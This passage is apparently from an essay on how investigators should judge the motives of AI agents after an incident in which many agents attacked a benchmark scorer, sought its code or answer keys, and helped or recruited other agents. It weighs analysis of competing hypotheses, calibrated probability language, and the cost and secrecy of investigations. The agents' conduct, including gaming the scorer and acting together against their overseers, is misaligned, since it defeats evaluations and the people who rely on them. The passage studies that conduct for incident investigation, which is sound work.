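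| PHASEONE[big] seemed to lose interest once its helpers found no link to the targets | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits badly |

Heuer's rule favors the explanation that the agents were helping or obeying others, because nothing in the table counts against it. But that is partly because the explanation predicts so little. An agent could do almost anything to help the group, and the explanation doesn't specify what the group wanted. The table also weights every item equally, although the sacrifices involved few agents and the last row describes only one.

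Experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses have been discouraging. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that the method reduced bias only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), 50 analysts, some of them trained in the method, worked on a problem whose correct answer could be calculated. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others, and their probabilities were less consistent. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging them across several analysts, improved accuracy much more.

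The first step, listing the rival explanations, may still be worth keeping because it makes investigators less likely to forget one. If OpenAI had listed "to learn how the scorer works" in July, its staff would have had a reason to look for evidence of it. That doesn't mean the table picks out the right explanation.

American intelligence agencies have to use words of probability with fixed meanings. In their standard, "likely" means a 55 to 80% chance. They must state confidence separately from probability, because confidence describes the quality of the evidence. For example, one can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

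There is decent evidence that analysts can give meaningful probabilities. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes checked 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts against what happened. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events the analysts called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time, and the analysts were slightly underconfident. But judgments about motives usually can't be checked the way forecasts can, so an investigator may have judged a hundred motives without ever learning which judgments were wrong.

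### One finding, rewritten

According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack was apparently "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by a wish to steal answer keys. Using the more successful of these methods, and only evidence that is already public, they could have written something like this:

> This finding covers what the agents hoped to get from Hugging Face, not how training produced that aim or which company decisions allowed the attack. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, and judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer or get its code, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. We considered four other explanations: that the agents wanted flags, wanted working exploits, were helping or obeying other agents, or were collecting access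 for later use. Flags are an unlikely aim, because agents on the board could already calculate them. Many agents thought their tasks were impossible, which counts against exploits, and most work on the board before the attack was about fooling the scorer. We cannot distinguish agents that wanted to understand the scorer for themselves from those that wanted to help the group do so. The downloads fit every explanation. No second reader has coded these transcripts, so we do not know the error rate. The two main groups would be equal if 15 of the 60 belonged with the 30. The analysis agent ran on a model that also took part in the attack. We could not rerun the main model. The most useful test would be to give agents the scorer's code and see whether they still attacked. It is likely (55–80%) that understanding the scorer was the most common main aim among agents that joined in that hour. Our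 confidence is low, because this judgment relies heavily on unchecked labels.

The 55–80% range is a judgment, and another investigator could reasonably choose a different one. The new version keeps the main conclusion but applies it only to one hour of recruits instead of the whole attack. It also splits "answer keys" into flags, which the evidence counts against strongly, and working exploits, which it counts against less. Unlike the original sentence, it leaves open the possibility that many of these agents were acting for the group.

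Wijk and colleagues disclosed several of these weaknesses, but not next to the headline finding. A summary has no room for six paragraphs, but the researchers could write in it that most of the agents sampled probably wanted to learn about the scorer, and that nobody had checked the coding.

### Cost, secrecy, delay and false precision

The checks would add work to investigations that are already hard to staff. To estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, investigators would need a random sample of about 62 agents. If two people each spent an hour on every sampled agent's decision to join, the work would take 124 hours, or about three working weeks for one person. That is modest beside the $400,000 in computing credits that Wijk and colleagues used. Reruns would cost far more because many of these agents ran for days, so it makes sense to require reruns only after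 the most serious incidents, which METR also wants investigated in depth.

Some transcripts contain trade secrets, and competitors might use long passages of reasoning to train their own models, so companies will object to publishing them. Air accident investigators have a similar problem with privacy. US law stops the NTSB from releasing cockpit recordings, so its investigators listen to the full recording and publish a transcript of the relevant parts. AI investigators could also see everything and publish less. Where OpenAI redacted the agents' budgets, the report could have given the fraction an agent had left. Investigators could also publish error rates and kappas, which don't reveal how a company trains its models.

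Delay is a more serious objection. The NTSB took more than two years to report on EgyptAir 990, and in that time an AI company would have replaced its model several times. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first reports so that the public gets basic facts sooner. A first report can be useful even if it leaves the motive undetermined, because a company can pause a test without knowing why its agents broke out. But the company needs to know why before it decides that a change to its training has solved the problem.

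Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. The English Court of Appeal raised this concern in 2010 in the murder case *R v T*. An expert had used likelihood ratios to assess a shoe print, and the court thought the data on the prevalence of such shoes was too poor to support them. The data on agents' motives is much poorer. Investigators should publish numbers that come from counts or tests, and label other estimates as judgment. But an investigator who writes "primarily" without a number is still making a claim about quantity, and the claim is harder to check.

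That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a range such as 55–80% is still a judgment, and nobody has yet tested how well investigators make such judgments. They could find out by practising on transcripts from models deliberately trained to have known motives.
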